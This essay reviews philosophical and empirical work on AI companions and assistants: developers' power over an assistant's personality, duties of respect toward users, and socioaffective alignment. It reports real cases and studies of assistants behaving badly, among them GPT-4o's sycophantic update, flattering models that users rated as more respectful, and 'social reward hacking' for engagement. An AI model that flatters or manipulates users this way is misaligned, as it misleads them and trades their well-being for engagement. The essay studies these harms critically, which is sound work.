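Even a chat with a barista passes this test, because the manager sets the menu and the hours but not the barista's personality. A nanny is a closer comparison. Parents can ask for stricter bedtimes or end the job, but if they dislike the nanny's temperament, they have to hire someone else.

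A developer can change an AI assistant's temperament overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and its replies became much more flattering, praising users uncritically and validating harmful ideas. OpenAI admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic" and withdrew the update within days. Users had not asked for the change and could not undo it from within a conversation.

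Lange objects to combining this power with a design that leads users to expect the commitment of a personal relationship. He doesn't think the power is wrong in itself, since novelists have it over their characters. He compares the developer to a financial firm whose scripts teach clients to rely on a particular adviser. The firm can't escape its obligations with a disclaimer. Even if it compensates clients fairly, it has encouraged them to expect stability while keeping the power to disappoint them. That is a weighty reason against such a design, although other considerations can outweigh it.

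When a companion expresses concern about a user's divorce, nobody in the conversation has taken on an obligation to keep caring. Lange calls this normative hollowing. When the user confides a secret, the company decides what happens to it, but the user can't confront the company as they would a friend. Lange calls this displaced vulnerability. After an unwelcome update, the companion can't apologize because it didn't make the change. The company can apologize, but only to the user as a customer. Lange calls this structural irreconcilability, and thinks that even reversing the update would be just another product decision.

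To explain why disclosure is not enough, Lange turns to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano secretly supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Lange argues that even if Roxane knew, she could not hold Cyrano to account by talking to Christian. That is true, but she could talk to Cyrano. If companies explained their changes and let users contest them, many users might not mind that this happened outside the chat. The objection is strongest where no such channel exists, and companies can provide one without giving the companion any independence.

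Lange also criticizes earlier work, including that of Manzini and colleagues, for treating the developer as an additional "layer" or "enabler" of a two-party relationship. This is unfair to Manzini and colleagues, who write that relationships with AI always involve three parties. They also define the developer's power much as Lange does, as the ability to make decisions that affect users with little risk of comparable consequences to itself. The idea of layered relationships comes from Earp and colleagues.

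Still, Lange has noticed that "The Code That Binds Us" uses its three-party account mainly when discussing care. When discussing autonomy, the paper attributes the imbalance of power to the assistant's lack of feelings, whereas Lange would attribute it to the company's control over the assistant. His explanation has the advantage that it would still apply if a future assistant did have feelings. The duties the paper sets out also focus on the end of a service, but the GPT-4o case shows that a company can unsettle a relationship while keeping the product running.

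### Notice, continuity and stepping back

His design principles fill part of that gap. A developer should not let a companion promise "I'll always be here for you" unless the company will honor that promise. Independent reviewers should examine updates that affect established relationships, and companies should face limits on making money from intimate disclosures. If a product implies continuity, the developer should offer portable chat histories, help with the transition if the service ends, and advance notice of personality changes, with time to opt out.

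The notice rule could backfire. If OpenAI had been required to announce its withdrawal of the GPT-4o update and let people opt out, some users would have kept the flattering version, probably including those it was harming most. Companies need to be able to make urgent safety repairs without waiting, and an outside party should check afterwards whether the repair was urgent.

Lange extends the argument to general-purpose systems that people use as companions, although nobody designed them for that. A developer that can foresee this use and permits it must either build the system to disengage from it or accept the resulting obligations. This gives developers the rule they lacked for the coding tutor. It applies as soon as they have reason to expect that lonely students will turn to the tutor for comfort.

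*We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Manzini also co-wrote, suggests what disengaging might involve. It proposes that an AI agent's engagement should depend on whether the user behaves appropriately. If the user does not, the agent could distance itself, disengage or discourage the user. This proposal holds users accountable for their conduct, whereas Lange's later argument concerns the company's conduct. Applying the method to dependence requires care, because a tutor that turns cold as soon as a distressed student confides in it may hurt that student as the Replika update hurt its users, though on a smaller scale.

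## Respect as a standard for how assistants treat people

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery argue in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (2024) that the usual way of judging language models misses some harms. A tutor that turns cold, for example, can hurt a student without saying anything false or toxic. Developers commonly ask whether a model's outputs are helpful, honest and harmless. These criteria apply to a sentence's content, but the same sentence can be kind in one situation and demeaning in another. Alberts and Keeling also co-wrote "The Code That Binds Us".

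"The Code That Binds Us" gives the example of the message "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" Someone who spent the day in bed after an operation might take it as mockery, and a wheelchair user might conclude that the designers never thought of them. The step count may be accurate and congratulations are usually friendly, so a filter that checked the message on its own would find nothing to remove.

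Alberts and colleagues sort such harms by how they come about. In direct harm, the exchange itself hurts the user, either overtly, as an insult does, or covertly, as when an assistant explains the basics to an expert. Other harms come from the assistant's influence on what the user does, for instance when it shames someone into running on an injured ankle. Harm can also build up over a relationship, as when an assistant repeats a mistake that the user took care to correct or forgets something the user considers important. Testing single replies can't reveal this cumulative harm, because each reply may be fine by itself.

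### What kind of respect

People often describe bad treatment as a lack of respect, but the word is vague. In 2018, Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues proposed in *Respectful Things* that smart devices should respect their users, and described four kinds of respect, from following a user's settings to looking after the user's well-being. Alberts and colleagues worry that this concept is too broad to settle which kind matters most when the kinds conflict, or to explain why disrespect is wrong, so they build a narrower one.

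Alberts and colleagues start with a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect is admiration for someone's merits, such as their honesty. Recognition respect means giving some feature its proper weight when you decide how to act. The feature needn't be a moral one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of a boxer who respects an opponent's right hook. Alberts and colleagues mean recognition respect for what makes someone a person, which everybody deserves equally. An assistant can therefore treat users respectfully without praising them.

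One account of what personhood demands is Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, which holds that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Many ethicists read this as a requirement to respect rational choice, and derive duties such as obtaining informed consent. Others emphasize the wrong of treating a person as an object or a lesser being. Alberts and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Adam Cureton's account of disabled adults whom others treat like children, by speaking to their carer instead of them, using a baby voice, or lavishing praise on mediocre achievements. People can do all of this without overriding anyone's choice, so a theory based only on consent would miss the insult. The "Well done!" for zero steps is insulting in much the same way.

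Person-centred care, an approach to healthcare with roots in humanist psychology, adds attention to the individual. Its practitioners try to see a patient's situation as the patient sees it, involve them in decisions, and help them help themselves. Two people with the same diagnosis may want different things, so it would be disrespectful to treat either as nothing more than the diagnosis.

The last ingredient is self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation and well-being. It holds that everyone has three basic needs. People need to feel that they act by their own will (autonomy), that they are capable (competence), and that other people understand them and are connected with them (relatedness). When others undermine these needs, people do worse, lose motivation and feel less well. Researchers have validated measures of all three, which makes the theory useful for testing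 assistants.

Alberts and colleagues prefer this psychological evidence to what they see as ambiguous ideas about dignity and human worth. But psychology can only show that condescension harms people, not that harmless condescension would be acceptable, and most of us think it wouldn't be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes reasons for respect as independent of what the respecter wants, and it reports Kant's view that we owe respect to everyone regardless of merit. Alberts and colleagues still need Kant's view to explain why condescension is wrong when it harms nobody.

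### The three duties

Alberts and colleagues use these sources to derive duties to affirm a user's autonomy, competence and self-worth. They intend the specific rules as prompts for judgment, because what counts as respectful depends on the person and the setting.

| Duty | Some of its rules for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Affirm autonomy | Don't manipulate users. Don't act for them without permission. Let them negotiate how it speaks to them and helps them. |
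| Affirm competence | Explain whatever may affect their choices. Wait for them to ask for extra help. Avoid baby talk unless they request it. |
| Affirm self-worth | Remember sensitive subjects and avoid causing hurt with them again. Don't brush off what users say. Say "sorry" only if it can learn from the mistake. |

The duties match the basic needs except in the last row, where self-worth replaces relatedness. This seems wise, though Alberts and colleagues don't present it as a safeguard. An assistant can take people seriously without becoming their friend, and a duty to make users feel connected could encourage developers to build assistants that befriend everybody, which may lead users to depend on them.

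Suppose the young user of the coding tutor writes, after three hours, that the program still crashes and that their father must be right to call them stupid. The tutor returns a complete corrected program, adds "Amazing effort!" and moves on to the next exercise. The code runs, and nothing in the reply is false or toxic. But the tutor has taken over the user's work without asking, which fails the duty about autonomy. It also fails the duty about competence, because handing over the solution with inflated praise suggests that it expects little of them. And it ignored the remark about the father, probably the most important part of the message.

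A better reply might point to the line that causes the crash and ask whether the user wants a hint or an explanation. It might add that all programmers get stuck like this, and that it sounds painful to hear that from a parent. If the tutor's earlier advice caused the bug, the tutor should apologize only if it can avoid repeating that advice. This is stricter than ordinary manners, but apologies soon become worthless if an assistant makes them every day for the same error.

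### Respect in behavior or in intentions

Machines can't hold attitudes toward people, so it may seem odd to ask them for respect. Babushkina's *What does it mean for a robot to be respectful?* (2022) argues that a robot can't respect people but can be respectful, provided its interactions reflect the respectful attitude of the humans who design and operate it.

Alberts and colleagues object that this view fits systems whose designers chose each behavior, but not language models, which produce new sentences that nobody at the company wrote or fully controls. Users may also feel demeaned regardless of what anyone intended. The researchers therefore look for respect in how the system behaves.

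The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Babushkina also requires the robot's actions to follow principles that express respect. A well-meaning team whose tutor insults a child would presumably fail her test too. But she denies that good behavior is enough, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports her. A teenager who despises adults is polite to a friend's parents to get the car. We'd say the teenager was manipulating them, and a company could do the same through a courteous assistant. To find out whether a user has been mistreated, it makes sense to start with behavior, as Alberts and colleagues do, but intentions matter when we ask whom to blame and whether the courtesy will last once it is no longer profitable.

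### Can a manipulative assistant make people feel respected?

Alberts and colleagues forbid manipulation in their first rule under autonomy. They also suggest using menus and buttons instead of conversation in some settings, because people can use these without feeling judged by another social being.

*The Code That Binds Us* often describes the duties of respect as affirming a person's *sense* of autonomy, competence and self-worth, but flattery can create that sense without supporting the qualities themselves. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and another to agree with users even when that meant getting facts wrong. On a five-point scale, people rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect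 and the flattering version 4.47. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time and the flattering version 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. The accurate version may have been tactless, which would count against it under the duties too. But a developer who measured respect by asking users would have chosen the flattering version. Asking users whether they feel competent has a similar problem. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people who used chatbots for support could come away feeling more capable, though the feeling might be provisional or misleading. The Kantian part of the account is more useful here than the psychological part, because flattery designed to keep someone talking treats them as a thing to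 steer even when it feels good, and a questionnaire about feelings won't detect that.

### Does remembering conflict with privacy?

An assistant has to remember that a subject is painful for someone in order to avoid it. Alberts and colleagues recognize that this conflicts with privacy, and that constant surveillance may make people feel controlled even if the data stays anonymous. As a compromise, they propose storing only the sensitive information that users would most expect the assistant to remember, or that would do the most harm if forgotten. They also want users to be able to see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

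That compromise doesn't remove the conflict, because the facts that are most harmful for an assistant to forget are often the most harmful to leak. Current practice also falls short of what they propose. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about users who donated their data. In 96% of cases, they found no explicit request to save anything. About half the memories contained psychological information, and 35% of participants had health information saved, although OpenAI's policy was not to store such details unless users asked. The figures for content are rough, because an AI model labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data.

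The duty about autonomy would seem to require the tutor to ask before keeping a note that a child's father calls them stupid, but the question could hurt the child. The tutor could probably do without the note. It could avoid jokes about stupidity with all its students, which would protect this child without storing information about anyone's family.

### Should an assistant wait for users to ask?

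The duties require assistants to wait until users want extra help and not to act for them without permission. Yet people want agents partly so that they don't have to ask for everything. Alberts and colleagues allow for this by treating the duties as dependent on context and by letting users negotiate how an assistant helps them, but they don't work out how much initiative is too much.

In a *Nature* comment, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem as a trade-off. In their example, a lawyer tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and it breaches privacy by sending the brief outside the in-house team. Asking first would have prevented this, but an assistant that asks about every email would be of little use. They suggest that agents check in before high-stakes decisions.

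An assistant that waits to be asked can also become too passive. In healthcare conversations, *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) found that language models typically preserved users' autonomy but rarely drew them into the discussion as patient-centred doctors do. This is awkward for Alberts and colleagues, whose account draws partly on person-centred care. Distinguishing between offering help and giving it mostly resolves the conflict. A tutor that asks a stuck student whether they would like a hint takes the initiative but leaves the decision to the student. Users can also give standing permission for routine tasks. Conflicts remain in emergencies, or when someone doesn't know enough to ask.

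### Single exchanges and whole relationships

The duties of respect apply to an assistant's conduct in each exchange, while the four values of Manzini and colleagues apply to the relationship over time, so an assistant can meet one standard and fail the other. An AI tutor might be considerate in every exchange and still become the only one the student confides in. Or it might do a student a great deal of good over a year but demean them once, and the good wouldn't make the remark acceptable.

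Developers can therefore use the duties to criticize a single reply, which they can't do with the test for benefit in "The Code That Binds Us". They still need to look at an assistant's long-term effects, even though the duties include cumulative harms, because a user can have no complaint about how an assistant treats them and still lose touch with their friends.

### Socioaffective alignment

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, by Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and three colleagues, cites Alberts and colleagues' case for judging interactions, but looks at how relationships develop over time. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue people's goals. Developers specify or demonstrate what people want, then use feedback to check whether the system delivers it. This works best if people's wants are stable and exist before they meet the system. In a relationship,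 though, the assistant can change both what users want and how they judge the assistant. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the user and the system influence each other.

The main danger is what "The Code That Binds Us" calls social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. In the social version, an assistant uses emotional and relational cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings from users, at the expense of their long-term well-being. Neither the assistant nor the company behind it has to intend this.

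They use the three basic needs to set out dilemmas, which they don't claim to solve:

- **Competence:** Should an assistant serve a user's present self or future self? It could make its help slightly harder to get so that people keep their skills, but that frustrates someone who just wants the task done.
- **Autonomy:** How can users' choices remain their own when the assistant helps to form their preferences? An assistant that filters an overload of information can make it easier to choose, and can also influence the choice.
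- **Relatedness:** How should people balance the comfort of an AI companion with their need for human connection?

There is now experimental evidence that preferences shift. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model's internal activity to create relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Yet they left people sadder when conversations ended and increased their desire for future AI companionship by 5.8 points. They had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

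This is good evidence that ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a warm assistant later, but weaker evidence of harm. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version, one extra person came to want it more while liking it less. They inferred this from four weeks of ratings, not from clinical signs of dependence.

A change in preferences isn't bad in itself, since people who make a friend also come to want more of that friend's company. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* acknowledges that it's hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. The duties of respect could help distinguish them. If an assistant made someone want more of its company by manipulating them, or by making them feel incapable without it, we have a reason to distrust the new preference even without knowing what the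 user would ideally want.

### The four values in Nature

Gabriel and colleagues restate the four values in their Nature comment and make some of them more specific. Respecting autonomy now includes giving users meaningful control over how deep and intense the interaction gets, and care becomes a task for the assistant as well as its developer. The comment also describes future agents that buy their users gifts or attend a graduation through smart glasses, which could make the agents seem even more like companions.

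"The Code That Binds Us" uses Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" to show what can go wrong. In the story, people raise childlike digital beings and struggle to save them after the company ends support. The paper calls on developers to be clear about how long a system will last, and to extend their duty of care to people who invest money as well as emotion in an AI companion.

Their biggest change is to flourishing, which "The Code That Binds Us" left as a set of open questions. They now want agents to be "a complement to, not a surrogate for, human relationships". A developer could test whether an agent meets this standard, for example by tracking whether users see less of their friends. But the standard is hard to apply to someone who has no friends. An AI companion may be a surrogate for that person and still be better than nothing, unless it makes them less likely to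 look for anyone else.
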